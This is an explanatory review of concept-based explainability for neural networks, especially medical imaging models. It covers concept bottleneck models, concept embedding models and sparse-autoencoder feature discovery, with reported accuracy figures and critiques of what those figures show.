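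In this method, people name the channels last, by looking at the pictures in which each channel had the most relevance. For a photograph of a northern flicker, a kind of woodpecker, the ordinary heatmap highlighted the head. Separate heatmaps for each channel showed contributions from channels that the researchers called "red spot" and "black eyes", on the head, and "dots", on the body, which contributed most. The researchers say these names are their own subjective reading of the pictures. *Explainable AI Insights Into EEG Classification and Its Alignment to Neural Correlates* applies the same method to recordings of electrical activity in the brain, where an expert might find it harder to name a channel by looking at examples.

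Achtibat and colleagues chose pictures by relevance because a strong response is a poor guide to what a channel does. In one network, four channels responded to the buttons in a photograph of a remote control. Two of them, which represented round buttons, counted in favour of "remote control". A third, which represented the keys of a computer keyboard, counted against it. The fourth, channel 446, was active but received no relevance; it mattered for recognising typewriter keyboards. A search based on activations alone would have identified all four as button detectors and might have listed channel 446 among the reasons for the answer.

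Relevance scores assign contributions according to chosen rules, so they depend on those rules. Switching a channel off and rerunning the network, as the researchers did with the watermark on the safe, is a more direct test.

### Diagnoses in a model for tables

Knauer, Beinrucker and Rodner (2026), in *ConceptTracer*, searched for diagnoses inside TabPFN, a general-purpose network for making predictions from tables. They gave it 64 facts about each patient in an emergency department, including vital signs, complaints and other illnesses, and had it predict outcomes such as death in hospital or transfer to intensive care. Given one patient who had the outcome and one who did not, it assigned the higher risk to the patient who had it 79–85% of the time. The concepts were diagnosis codes from the International Classification of Diseases, ranging from broad groups such as "diseases of the circulatory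 system" to single conditions.

ConceptTracer computes two numbers for each pair of a neuron and a diagnosis code. Saliency is the mutual information between them, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, which measures how much the neuron's activation reveals about whether the patient has the diagnosis. Unlike a concept activation vector, saliency can detect nonlinear relationships. Selectivity is the neuron's saliency for one code divided by the sum of its saliencies for all codes. If a neuron has a saliency of 0.3 for heart failure and 0.1 for each of three other codes, its selectivity for heart failure is 0.3/0.6, or 0.5. Adding six more codes with a saliency of 0.1 each lowers the selectivity to 0.25, although the network hasn't changed. Knauer and colleagues warn about this effect, and their broadest codes, of which there were only 24, did have higher selectivity than the narrower ones.

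To rule out coincidences, they shuffled the diagnoses among the patients many times and kept only pairs whose values beat the shuffled ones. Fewer than 1% of the 4,608 neurons (192 in each of 24 layers) passed, which is at most 46. One of them, in the first layer, tracked disorders of fluid and salt balance but tracked dehydration much less closely, even though the table combines the two in a single entry. Another, near the output, tracked circulatory disease in general.

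It isn't clear how much these neurons explain. The table already lists conditions such as high blood pressure and irregular heartbeat, so a neuron that tracks circulatory disease may largely repeat its input. For transfers to intensive care, the neurons that stood out most tracked mental disorders, particularly depression. A doctor would want to know whether a history of depression changes the model's estimated chance of a transfer. Saliency and selectivity can't show this because they measure only association.

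### Readable but not used

In *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025), Huang and Chang tested separately whether a concept can be read from a network's activations and whether the network uses those activations. They studied a vision transformer that counts from one to ten black shapes on a white grid without mistakes. The network has a separate list of activations for each patch of the picture, and one summary list from which it computes its answer. Huang and Chang trained linear classifiers to read the count from these lists. They also took the activations of one patch from a picture with two shapes and inserted them at the same place in the network while it processed a picture with one shape. If the answer changes from 1 to 2, the network uses those activations.

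In the final layers, a classifier could read the total count from the patch of a single shape with over 90% accuracy, but swapping the patch's activations had no effect. In the middle layers, the count was hard to read from such patches, but swapping their activations changed the answer. The count was also readable from the summary list by the middle layers, but swapping the list changed the answer only near the end. At the last layer, the patches could hardly matter because the answer comes from the summary list alone. Someone judging by readability would still have chosen those patches as the place where the network keeps its count.

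Medical concepts are also difficult to measure because they tend to occur together. In *ICON decomposition*, Rane, Simnacher and colleagues (2026) trained a network to classify skin lesions using ordinary photographs, then tested it on photographs in which they had pasted a microscope lens into many of the melanoma images. The network had never seen this artefact in training, so it couldn't have learned to rely on it. Yet the importance that linear classifiers assigned to the lens rose with its correlation with melanoma in the test images, reaching up to 12% of the total for all the listed concepts and diagnoses. Concept activation vectors flagged the lens too. This is probably because the layer holds information about melanoma, which a classifier can use to predict the lens when nearly every melanoma image contains one.

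Their method, ICON, measures how much of the variation in a layer's activations each concept explains after accounting for the other concepts and the diagnosis. The lens explained less than 1% in the last two layers. The early layers represented it, as they would anything else visible in the picture, but the network had filtered it out by the fourth layer before the output. A second classifier, which had learned to use the lens, retained this information through to its prediction.

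Results were similar for brain scans. For a network that estimates people's age from a scan, linear classifiers ranked employment status as the most important concept after age itself, presumably because older people are more likely to have retired. ICON attributed about 77% of the variation in the prediction to age and almost none to employment. A separate statistical test found no evidence that the prediction depended on employment status once age was known. For another network, which detected binge drinkers with 60% accuracy, ICON identified sex as important. When Rane and colleagues retrained the network on data in which sex and drinking were unrelated, its accuracy fell to 53.3%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. The original network had therefore probably relied mostly on brain differences between men and women, not on signs of heavy drinking.

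This retraining is better evidence than the ICON scores, which also come from observation alone. When two concepts overlap, ICON assigns the shared part to the stronger one. That prevents false alarms but could hide a weaker concept that the network uses, which is a drawback in a tool for finding hidden biases. About 22% of the variation in the age prediction had no linear explanation in age or any of the 30 concepts.

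The opposite mistake, overlooking a concept that the network uses, can happen even when the concept is perfectly readable. In *Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence* (2025), each concept has one direction for reading it and another along which its presence changes the activations. An invented example shows why these can differ. Suppose a veil adds V to the first of two activations and brightness adds n to both:

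a₁ = V + n, a₂ = n

Subtracting the activations detects the veil at any brightness, since a₁ − a₂ = V, so a good classifier learns the direction (1, −1). But adding a veil moves the activations along (1, 0). If the network computes z = a₁ + a₂, adding a veil with V = 1 raises z by 1, but the sensitivity along (1, −1) is 1 − 1 = 0, so TCAV would show that veils have no effect. *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* (2025) notes that some later versions of TCAV replace the trained classifier with the difference between the average activations of the two sets of pictures. In this example, that difference gives the right direction if both sets are equally bright on average.

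A network may also use a concept for one output but not another, so a claim that it uses a concept should name the output. *Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model* (2026) describes a physics model whose activations contain well-validated concepts. Removing these concepts did not change the model's prediction of the particle's direction. But when the researchers trained a second output on the same activations to estimate uncertainty, that output depended on the concepts.

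Researchers usually test whether a model uses a property that a classifier can detect in its activations by removing that property. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) summarises an influential version by Elazar and colleagues, who found the direction a classifier used to detect a property, deleted it from a language model's activations, and measured how much the model's performance changed. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) applies a finer version to a classifier that detects whether a statement is true, using a sparse autoencoder to break the language model's activations into features. Removing features important to both the classifier and the model changed up to 27% of the model's answers. Removing the same number of features changed 6% when they were important only to the classifier and 1% when they were chosen at random. The features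 most important to the classifier and those most important to the model overlapped by only about 12%.

The most natural way to test the influence of a clinical sign is to change it in the image and see how the prediction changes, but it is hard to change only one sign. Rahman and colleagues ran this test on six melanoma classifiers, using an image generator with a control for each feature. Turning up pigmentation raised the melanoma score z by 2.77 on average, enough to move a probability from 50% to 94%, while turning up blood vessels raised it by only 0.29. A statistical analysis of real photographs had instead suggested that blood vessels were the strongest influence in all six classifiers. However, these two controls also changed other features. Based on scores from a separate model, the pigmentation control increased the blue-whitish veil by more than twice as much as pigmentation itself,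 relative to how much each varies in real photographs. The blood vessel control weakened other features, and a follow-up analysis suggested that this had hidden part of the classifiers' response to the vessels.

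## Performance studies of models built on named concepts

A user can correct a concept bottleneck model one concept at a time, but a common worry is that restricting a network to a short list of concepts will cause it to make more mistakes. By 2009, researchers had built such models to recognise faces and animals, but ordinary neural networks soon outperformed them. Researchers have since mostly measured how much the restriction lowers accuracy and tried to reduce that loss.

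### Predicting the concepts first

Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, write the model as two functions, one applied after the other:

ŷ = f(g(x))

The function g turns an image x into k concept scores, and f computes the answer ŷ from those scores alone. Building such a model involves resizing one layer of an ordinary network to k units and training each unit to match one concept. Every training image therefore needs a label for each concept, c₁ to c_k, as well as the correct answer y.

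Let L_Y measure the error in the answer and L_C the error in a concept score. There are three ways to train the model, each of which minimises a sum over the training images:

- Independent training fits f to the true concept values, minimising Σ L_Y(f(c), y), and separately fits g to the concept labels, minimising Σ Σ_j L_C(g_j(x), c_j).
- Sequential training fits g in the same way, then fits f to the scores that g produces, minimising Σ L_Y(f(g(x)), y).
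- Joint training fits both at once, minimising Σ [L_Y(f(g(x)), y) + λ Σ_j L_C(g_j(x), c_j)].

λ sets how heavily concept errors count in training. As λ approaches 0, the concept labels stop affecting it and the model becomes an ordinary network.

Suppose f is a weighted sum of three concepts that a model looks for in a mole, with invented numbers:

| | Score | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
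| Blue-whitish veil | 0.9 | 2.0 | 1.8 |
| Irregular streaks | 0.2 | 1.5 | 0.3 |
| Even pigment network | 0.7 | −1.0 | −0.7 |
| Constant | | | −1.5 |
| Total | | | −0.1 |

A total of −0.1 gives a melanoma probability of 0.475. If a doctor sees clear streaks and changes the second score to 1, the total rises to 1.1 and the probability to 0.75. A correction changes the total by the weight times the change in the score, so raising the veil score from 0.9 to 1 would add only 0.2.

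The effect of a correction also depends on how f was trained. In independent training, f learns from true values of 0 and 1, so a corrected score of 1 resembles its training inputs. In sequential training, f learns from g's scores. If g rarely gave streaks more than 0.6, f might have learned a weight of 2.5 to make up for the low scores. The doctor's 1 would then add 2.5 instead of 1.5, and the probability would jump to 0.89.

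### Knees and birds

Koh and colleagues tested the design on two tasks. The first was to grade arthritis from 0 to 3 in 36,369 knee X-rays from 4,172 patients. The ten concepts described bone spurs, narrowing of the joint space and hardening of the bone in different parts of the knee. The second task was to identify which of 200 bird species appeared in each of 11,788 photographs, using 112 yes-or-no concepts such as wing colour and beak shape.

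| Model | Knees: root-mean-square error, in grades | Birds: share misidentified |
|---|---|---|
| Independent bottleneck | 0.435 | 24.0% |
| Sequential bottleneck | 0.418 | 24.3% |
| Joint bottleneck | 0.418 | 19.9% |
| Ordinary network | 0.441 | 17.5% |

All three versions of the bottleneck network had slightly lower errors than the ordinary network on knees, but their error rates on birds were 2.4 to 6.8 percentage points higher. An ordinary network that also learned to predict the concepts, but did not have to use them, did best on birds, misidentifying 16.2%, so concept labels can improve a network's accuracy without explaining its answers.

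The knee task suits a bottleneck unusually well, because radiologists use these same concepts when they assign the grade. With a quarter of the training data, the sequential model matched the ordinary network trained on all of it. Koh and colleagues offer a partial explanation, for a simplified case in which the concepts and the answer are noisy linear functions of d input numbers. As the training set grows, the bottleneck's excess error divided by the ordinary model's is at most

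((k/d)σ_Y² + σ_C²) / (σ_Y² + σ_C²)

where σ_Y² and σ_C² are the amounts of noise in the answers and the concepts. With 10 concepts, 1,000 inputs, σ_Y² = 1 and σ_C² = 0.1, this comes to 0.11/1.1, or one tenth. So a bottleneck helps most when there are few concepts and experts label them more consistently than they label the answer.

Koh and colleagues started with eighteen knee concepts and kept ten. They dropped the other eight, including cysts and calcium deposits, because almost no X-rays showed them and including them made the grades less accurate. This was a sensible engineering choice, but the model's explanations can't include cysts, even when a radiologist would notice one.

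The researchers also tested whether the concepts could be read from the ordinary network after training. Linear classifiers trained on its activations got 9% of the bird concepts wrong, compared with 3% for the bottleneck models. On the knee data, the average error was 0.68, compared with 0.53. A network that has never been trained on a field's concepts may represent them only roughly, which limits what any post-hoc method can recover.

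In another experiment, Koh and colleagues pasted the birds onto new backgrounds, so that each species always appeared in one type of place during training and in a different one during testing. The ordinary network misidentified 62.7% of the birds and the bottleneck models 48.2–49.6%. Many species share a concept such as "black wings", so the concept appears against many backgrounds, and the part of the model that predicts concepts is less likely to associate it with any one of them. Both error rates are still very high, and Koh and colleagues don't expect every set of concepts to reduce the errors caused by a change of background.

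### Replacing wrong concepts with true values

The main attraction of the design is being able to correct concepts. In the knee experiment, replacing two concept scores with their true values reduced the error from over 0.4 to about 0.3. A program, not a person, made these corrections by inserting the recorded labels, always starting with the concept that had helped most on a separate set of X-rays. Most of the recorded values came from a single radiologist, so Koh and colleagues suggest that one radiologist working with the model might outperform either alone, though they say that showing this would need careful studies with people.

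The bird corrections were more artificial. The original labels came from untrained online workers who often disagreed, so Koh and colleagues gave every bird of a species the same values, decided by majority vote. A "true" value therefore describes the species and may not match the bird in the photograph, and a program that supplies enough of these values nearly identifies the species. Even so, accuracy improved a lot only after the program had corrected several groups of concepts, which it chose at random. Koh and colleagues call these results optimistic.

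Correcting the concepts sometimes didn't help. Inserting the true values made the grades slightly worse in a joint knee model trained with λ = 0.01, which gave the concepts very little weight. The model's "bone spur" score had drifted too far from what radiologists mean by a bone spur. The researchers also replaced the small network used as f with a weighted sum. The model was about as accurate as before, but corrections improved it less, and they could not explain why. This result is awkward because a weighted sum is the version of f that a doctor can read.

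### Giving each concept more room

A few yes-or-no concepts often don't contain enough information to determine the answer. Espinosa Zarlenga, Barbiero and colleagues (2022), in *Concept Embedding Models*, represent each concept by a list of numbers instead of a single score. For each image, the network computes one vector c⁺ for the concept being present, another vector c⁻ for its being absent, and a probability p that it is present. It then passes on the mixture

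ĉ = p·c⁺ + (1 − p)·c⁻

A user corrects the concept by setting p to 1 or 0. During training, the researchers did this at random to a quarter of the concepts, so that the rest of the model adapted to corrections.

These models were at least as accurate as ordinary networks. On photographs of faces, with only six concepts and 256 possible answers, they were 5 percentage points more accurate than a network trained without concepts. On one artificial task, they beat single-score bottlenecks by up to 45 points.

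The extra accuracy comes with concept leakage, meaning that a concept's vector carries information that isn't part of that concept. This is easiest to see in a task where the answer is "yes" if exactly one of two concepts is present. Suppose f is a weighted sum, as it usually is in these models, and each vector depends only on whether its own concept is present. The total is then u(c₁) + v(c₂). The two "yes" cases require u(1) + v(0) and u(0) + v(1) to be positive, and the two "no" cases require u(0) + v(0) and u(1) + v(1) to be negative. But both pairs add up to u(0) + u(1) + v(0) + v(1), which can't be positive and negative at once. A concept embedding model that solves this task must therefore have leakage in at least one concept's vector, and the user can't see it there because the user sees only p.

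Simulated corrections to randomly chosen concepts still made the models considerably more accurate. The models also tolerated a few deliberately wrong corrections better than single-score bottlenecks did. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues suggest that this is because the vector for the wrong state still contains useful information about the answer. But the model may therefore continue to use other information stored in the veil's vectors after a doctor sets "veil" to absent.

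They compared this design with "hybrid" bottlenecks, which add unlabelled units alongside the concept scores. The hybrids were also accurate, but correcting their concept scores had little effect, presumably because f could base its predictions mostly on the unlabelled units.

### Doing without concept labels

Concept labels are expensive, and most medical datasets don't have them. *Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (Yuksekgonul, Wang and Zou, 2022) uses concept activation vectors to convert a trained network into a concept bottleneck model. The method learns a vector v for each concept from 50 pairs of images, which can come from a different dataset. The concept's score for a new image with activations a is (a·v)/|v|², and a weighted sum of the scores gives the answer. If the concepts leave out too much of the information needed for the answer, the method adds a residual path, a second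 weighted sum that contributes to the answer directly from the activations.

The reported metric for skin lesions is the AUC, the chance that the model scores a randomly chosen malignant case higher than a randomly chosen benign one.

| Task | Original network | Concepts only | Concepts and residual path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 kinds of everyday object, accuracy | 88.8% | 77.7% | 87.1% |
| 100 kinds of everyday object, accuracy | 70.1% | 52.0% | 68.0% |
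| Bird species, accuracy | 61.2% | 58.8% | 61.0% |
| Skin lesions (HAM10000), AUC | 0.963 | 0.947 | 0.962 |
| Skin lesions (ISIC), AUC | 0.821 | 0.736 | 0.801 |

Eight dermatological concepts were enough to match the original network on the first of two skin datasets, but on the second the AUC fell by 0.085, so the concepts left out much of what the network used there. Yuksekgonul and colleagues nevertheless write that the concepts were enough on both. The weights were consistent with medical knowledge, with veils and irregular streaks counting towards malignancy and regular streaks against it.

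The residual path restores most of the lost accuracy, but a doctor can't interpret it. *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones* (2025) describes this as keeping performance but sacrificing faithfulness to the bottleneck. Koh and colleagues had warned about such side channels because a model that also receives the image by another route may detect the same bone spur there, where correcting the "bone spur" score has no effect. Yuksekgonul and colleagues limit the problem by freezing the concept part and training the residual path last. They found that the residual path mainly fixed mistakes and left confident predictions unchanged, but they acknowledge that it may dominate when the concepts are inadequate.

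Oikarinen, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) also automated the choice of concepts in *Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models*. They asked the language model GPT-3 to list the most important features for recognising each class, then removed phrases that were too long, too close to the name of a class or too similar to each other. They used CLIP, a model trained to match images with text, to score how strongly each phrase applied to each image. They then trained one unit for each phrase so that its activations across many images followed CLIP's scores, and discarded the units that followed them poorly.

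On ImageNet, a standard dataset with 1,000 classes, the model used 4,505 concepts and reached 71.95% accuracy, compared with 76.13% for the original network. Each class was limited to about 25 to 35 concepts with non-zero weights to keep the explanations short. An ordinary network with the same limit on its last layer reached 74.35%, so the limit accounts for a little under half of the loss in accuracy. On a bird dataset, the model reached 74.31% without using any of the dataset's concept labels, compared with 76.70% for the original network.

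The process is quick and cheap. *Language in a Bottle* (2022), which also takes its concepts from GPT-3, reports that generating 500 candidate sentences takes about five minutes and costs about 20 cents per class. But how well a concept matches its name now depends on how well CLIP represents the phrase. Yuksekgonul and colleagues, who also tried CLIP, found it good at everyday concepts such as "red" and "thorns" but less reliable for specialised ones such as blue-whitish veils. The method therefore probably works least well in fields such as dermatology, where expert labels cost the most. Some newer systems, such as *Discover-then-Name* (2024) and *Concepts from Representations* (2026), first discover features in the network and then name them.

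### Contributions that add up exactly

Parchami-Araghi, Rao and colleagues (2025), in *FaCT*, make the step from pixels to concepts traceable as well, by using layers known as B-cos layers. Unlike an ordinary unit, a B-cos unit adds no constant, and it scales its weights by how closely the input points in their direction. In a simple version, with weights w of length 1, the output is

(w·x) × |cos(w, x)|

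For w = (1, 0) and x = (3, 4), the cosine is 0.6 and the output is 3 × 0.6 = 1.8. For this input, the unit acts like a weighted sum with weights (0.6, 0). A chain of such layers also reduces exactly to a single weighted sum for any one image.

FaCT places a sparse autoencoder in the middle of the network and computes the answer only from the features the autoencoder finds. Each class score is exactly the sum of the features' contributions, and each feature's activation is exactly the sum of contributions from pixels. In a photograph of a school bus, the colour yellow accounted for 4.3% of the "school bus" score. When the model mistook a basketball game for volleyball, features for balls, jerseys and limbs had contributed to the scores for both sports.

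Adding the autoencoder to the B-cos networks reduced their accuracy on ImageNet by less than 3%. Parchami-Araghi and colleagues tested whether each feature responds to similar things in different images by using another vision model to compare the regions it highlights. FaCT's features scored 0.37 on this measure and the network's single channels scored 0.09, where 0 is the score for random regions. On a five-point scale, 38 volunteers also rated FaCT's features much easier to interpret than the channels. A high rating shows that a volunteer could see a pattern, but it may not be the pattern the feature responds to.

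A concept's contribution to an exact sum can differ from the effect of removing that concept. In the small example above, the second input contributes 0 × 4 = 0, but removing it changes the input to (3, 0), which raises the cosine to 1 and the output from 1.8 to 3. This can happen because the weights depend on the whole input.

In a separate deletion test on 400 images, Parchami-Araghi and colleagues removed features one at a time, starting with the largest contribution. The score fell faster than when they ranked the features by either of two older measures of importance. Part of the early drop came from a few features that were active in every image and probably represent an average image, which wouldn't help explain a particular prediction. But ranking by contribution still did better when they left those features in place.

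FaCT's features also have no names. The researchers used CLIP to label the six features in the basketball example, choosing the best of three suggestions for each. "Balls" and "jerseys" fitted well, but the label for the feature they had described as limbs was "flexible". FaCT therefore describes the calculation more exactly than earlier bottlenecks do, but not yet in a field's own terms.

### Eight concepts for lung nodules

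A recent medical model shows how little named concepts can matter to an accurate prediction. Ali, Iftikhar and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-Scale Hybrid Concept Bottleneck Network for Explainable 3D Lung Nodule Malignancy Classification*, trained a network to judge whether small growths in CT scans of the lungs are malignant. It predicts eight properties that radiologists rate, such as how spiky a nodule's edge is and whether it contains calcium. It then adds two scores:

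z = z_image + g·z_concepts

The first comes directly from the network's internal representation through a side channel, and the second comes through a bottleneck of eight concepts. The weight g is learned and starts at about 0.35.

On held-out nodules from the dataset used for training, the model was 87.34% accurate, with an AUC of 94.35%. On a second dataset, accuracy fell to 80.41% and the AUC to 78.65%, and the model missed 27 of 74 malignant nodules. Accuracy overstates the model's performance here because 462 of the 536 nodules in the second dataset were benign, so calling every nodule benign would have been 86% accurate. The task was also easier than a radiologist's. The labels came from radiologists' ratings of how suspicious each nodule looked, and Ali and colleagues left out the 58.5% of nodules in the first dataset with intermediate ratings.

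To test whether the concepts affected the result, they then kept the rest of the network fixed and replaced the predicted concept values with zeros, averages, values from other patients and values based on the radiologists' ratings. The probabilities barely changed, and every diagnosis stayed the same. A radiologist who corrected the model's description of a nodule would therefore have had almost no influence on the model's diagnosis.

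The concept labels may still have been useful during training, because a version trained without them had a lower AUC on validation data. Koh and colleagues' best bird classifier benefited from concept labels in a similar way. Ali and colleagues therefore call their model "concept-guided" and advise against treating the concepts as a complete causal explanation of its decisions. Few papers in this area run such a test on their own model, and readers could not have inferred the result from the accuracy figures alone.

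### What accuracy can show about an explanation

Comparing accuracy shows how much of it a hospital would give up by choosing a model with concepts over one without. If a model restricted to yes-or-no concepts does much worse than an ordinary network, even when given the correct values for those concepts, the list of concepts is probably missing something that matters.

High accuracy is much weaker evidence that the list of concepts is good, because a bottleneck can be accurate even when its concepts are meaningless. *Concept Flow Models* (2026) describes a test that used random, meaningless concepts to classify ten kinds of everyday object. Ordinary bottlenecks became more accurate as the number of these concepts grew, and even a design built to resist this effect reached 75%, where guessing would give 10%. Accurate concept scores are not conclusive evidence either, because they can still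 leak information, as *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) and *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) point out.

Rounding a model's concept scores to 0 or 1 is one way to find out how much the model depends on leaked information. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) describes a test on datasets built so that the concepts had no connection with the answer, which was one of two classes. A bottleneck with graded scores was still highly accurate. When the researchers rounded the scores, accuracy fell to about 50%, the level expected from guessing. But rounding also hides the model's uncertainty from the user, because it turns a doubtful 0.55 into a definite 1.

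## Concept discovery studies and what experts learned from them

In concept discovery, researchers look for structure in a trained network's activations and then try to name what they find. Most bottleneck models instead start from a list of concepts.

### Separating mixed neurons

Single neurons are often hard to name because they are polysemantic, which means they respond to several unrelated things. The review *From conservation scores to language models* reports this for models trained on protein sequences. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a model stores more features than it has neurons by using overlapping directions.

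Suppose a layer has two neurons but stores three features of a photograph: a veil along (1, 0), hairs along (0, 1) and a pen mark along (0.6, 0.8). Both neurons respond to pen marks, but the first also responds to veils and the second to hairs, so neither can be named after a single feature.

Researchers train a sparse autoencoder to recover such directions from the activations alone. In the version that De Santis, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations*, describe, an encoder turns the layer's activations a into a usually longer list of feature values h, and a decoder rebuilds the activations from that list:

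h = ReLU(W_E(a − b_D) + b_E)

â = W_D h + b_D

ReLU sets negative values to zero, and training adjusts the weights W and the constants b. Each column of W_D is one feature's direction, so apart from a constant, â is a sum of directions multiplied by their feature values. Training minimises the average, over all training images, of

‖a − â‖² + λ Σ|h_j|

The first term, the reconstruction loss, measures how far the rebuilt activations are from the originals. The second, the sparsity penalty, pushes most feature values to zero, and λ sets its strength. Many recent autoencoders instead keep a fixed number of the largest feature values and set the rest to zero.

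In the example, a photograph whose only feature is a pen mark of strength 3 produces the activations (1.8, 2.4). A decoder with the three correct directions can rebuild these exactly as 3 times "pen mark", or as 1.8 times "veil" plus 2.4 times "hairs". The penalty is 3λ for the first description and 4.2λ for the second, so training favours the first, which is correct. But a mole with a veil of strength 1.8 and hairs of strength 2.4 would produce the same activations, and the autoencoder would probably encode them as a pen mark. The method therefore works best when few features are present at once, but signs of disease often appear together.

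### Naming the features

The features have no names after training. *Discover-then-Name* compares each feature's direction with CLIP's representations of a large set of phrases and names the feature after the closest phrase. Other researchers show an expert or a language model examples that activate a feature and ask what the examples have in common.

Bouzid, Bannur and colleagues (2025), in *Insights into a radiology-specialised multimodal large language model with sparse autoencoders*, used a language model to name features of MAIRA-2, a Microsoft model that drafts reports on chest X-rays. For nearly all of the 16,384 features, they gave GPT-4o 50 examples, some of which activated the feature strongly and some not at all, and asked for a description. A language model then used only the description to guess which of about 200 new examples activated the feature. The researchers scored the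 guesses by F1, which combines precision (the share of the chosen examples that are right) with recall (the share of the right examples that were chosen):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

If 100 examples activate the feature and the language model chooses 120, including 90 of those 100, precision is 0.75, recall is 0.9 and F1 is about 0.82. Random guessing would score about 0.5.

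Only 288 features (1.8%) scored above 0.75, and 46% scored below 0.5. Some of the 288 do not represent clinical concepts. One description with a score of 0.96 was about placing or removing chest tubes, but another with 0.93 was about the use of the word "however". Some descriptions were near-duplicates. *MedSAE* (2025), which used a medical language model to name features of a different chest X-ray model, also produced near-duplicates. Two of its best-scoring descriptions were of a normal chest X-ray.

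The 1.8% figure may be too low, because a meaningful feature can score low if its description is bad. Other researchers had questioned how reliably GPT-4o reads X-rays, so Bouzid and colleagues gave it only the accompanying text, and it could easily have missed a purely visual feature. They also tested whether some of the well-named features affected MAIRA-2's reports, by adding a feature's direction to the activations while the model was writing. In some reports only the intended content changed, while in others unrelated content changed or nothing did.

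The share with a match is much higher for concepts than for features. *Towards Interpretable Protein Structure Prediction with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) tested a protein model for 476 protein properties from the Swiss-Prot database. For 233 of them (48.9%), at least one feature's activations matched the database's annotations with an F1 above 0.5. There were at most 2,677 matching pairs of a feature and a property, so at most about 13% of the autoencoder's 20,480 features matched any of the properties. In a much smaller protein model, 15–20% of properties had a match. *InterPLM* (2024) used the same kind of test and found that autoencoder features matched Swiss-Prot properties better than single neurons did, which is a good reason to use autoencoders even if most of their features have no known meaning.

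The share is higher still when experts only have to judge whether a feature's example images belong together. In a blinded study of a tool called *Histoscope*, two pathologists judged that 82% of the image sets for a tissue model's features each showed a single thing. This test is easier than Bouzid and colleagues' because it doesn't require a name that predicts which new images will activate the feature.

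A small set of features can also be useful without having the right names. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Medical Image Representation Learning* (2026), Wesp, Holland and colleagues described CT and MRI images using ten features and retained up to 87.8% of the original model's performance on later tasks.

### Tying features to pathologists' outlines

Researchers can also use experts' labels to shape the features during training. Zafeiriou, Kallipolitis and Maglogiannis (2026) did this for prostate cancer in *Transferable Named Sparse Features for Morphology-based Gleason Grading*. Pathologists grade this cancer by how its glands are arranged, giving tumour areas a pattern from 3 to 5, with 5 the most serious. The researchers first trained an autoencoder with 2,048 features on biopsies, then trained it further on tissue samples in which three pathologists had outlined structures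 such as cribriform glands, which have several holes, like a sieve. For each structure, the training selected a small set of features whose values predicted how many of the three pathologists had outlined it.

This named 69 features, or 3.4% of the total. To check them, the researchers added up the features for each structure and compared the sum with outlines drawn by pathologists whose work had not been used to train that version. The AUC was 0.90 for cribriform glands and 0.95 for cords of tumour cells, but only 0.72 for comedonecrosis, a sign of advanced cancer. On biopsies from another hospital, the cribriform features reached an AUC of 0.85 without further training.

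A separate network graded the tissue using all 2,048 features, so the researchers could test whether it relied on the named ones. Setting each pattern's named features to zero removed 98% of the network's predictions of pattern 3, 49% of pattern 4 and 90% of pattern 5. Removing equally active random sets of unnamed features changed the number of predictions by between −15% and +31%, so the named features clearly mattered. But about half of the pattern 4 predictions remained without them, so an explanation that listed only named features would leave out much of what the network uses to recognise pattern 4.

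### Different features from the same activations

Zafeiriou and colleagues cite two 2025 papers on the reliability of the features that sparse autoencoders find. Paulo and Belrose showed that autoencoders trained on the same activations can find different features if they start from different random weights. Leask and colleagues showed that the features need not form a complete or uniquely correct set. If the feature behind an explanation appears in one training run but not the next, the explanation depends partly on chance.

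The features researchers find in a network may also depend on the size of the autoencoder they choose, and labelling budgets can limit that size. Bouzid and colleagues got the most accurate reconstruction from an autoencoder four times as large as the one they used, but chose the smaller one partly because a language model had to name every feature. De Santis and colleagues also limited the size of their autoencoders to keep labelling affordable.

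One reply is that features can be useful without being unique. Zafeiriou and colleagues point out that changing a feature can alter a model's behaviour as the feature's name suggests. They say this supports treating the feature as meaningful, even if another autoencoder would divide the activations differently. Similarly, a map can accurately divide a country into either counties or river basins.

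Their second reply is an experiment in which they repeated the training with pathologists' outlines seven times, including three times on autoencoders trained separately from scratch. The AUC changed by less than 0.01 between runs for five of the six structures, but ranged from 0.72 to 0.86 for comedonecrosis, which had only five features. So different autoencoders can support equally accurate detection of the same structure. But the pathologists' outlines guided every run towards the same six structures, so we can't infer from this result whether features discovered without labels would recur. Before showing doctors a feature found without labels, developers could train several autoencoders and check whether a similar feature appears in most of them.

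### Building a bottleneck from a network's own features

In March 2026, MIT News, in *Improving AI models’ ability to explain their predictions*, reported on a way to turn any trained vision model into a concept bottleneck model. This is the method of De Santis and colleagues. They argue that concepts a network has already learned for a task should predict the answer better than concepts that a person or a language model chose in advance. The method has five steps:

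1. Train a sparse autoencoder on the network's activations and discard features that are almost never active.
2. Show GPT-4.1 ten images that strongly activate a feature, with the relevant regions highlighted, and ten that don't activate it. Ask for a short name that isn't the name of a class, and merge features whose names mean nearly the same thing.
3. Have GPT-4.1 label about 1,000 images for each concept as showing it or not.
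4. Train a new layer on these labels to predict the concepts from the original network's activations.
5. Train a weighted sum of the concept scores to give the answer, with a penalty that keeps most weights at zero.

The autoencoder already gives a value for every feature, but De Santis and colleagues include steps 3 and 4 because a feature's name is only a hypothesis about what it responds to. The new layer learns how GPT-4.1 uses the name, even if the original feature responded to something slightly different. The explanation therefore applies to the new model and is weaker evidence about how the original network made its decisions.

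In the paper, five is the average number of concepts per prediction, although MIT News describes it as a limit. To count the concepts behind a score, De Santis and colleagues multiply each concept's value by its weight, ignore the sign, and find the smallest number of concepts that make up 95% of the total. If the contributions are 4, 3, 1.5, 1, 0.3 and 0.2, they add up to 10 and the first four make up 9.5, so the count is four. The researchers adjusted the penalty until the average count was five. A single prediction can depend on more than five concepts, and the remaining 5% of the total can come from many others.

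| Task | Concepts available | Original network | New method | Best other bottleneck tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 bird species | 278 | 76.67% | 73.70% | 69.12% |
| 7 kinds of skin lesion | 73 | 79.37% | 72.75% | 64.55% |
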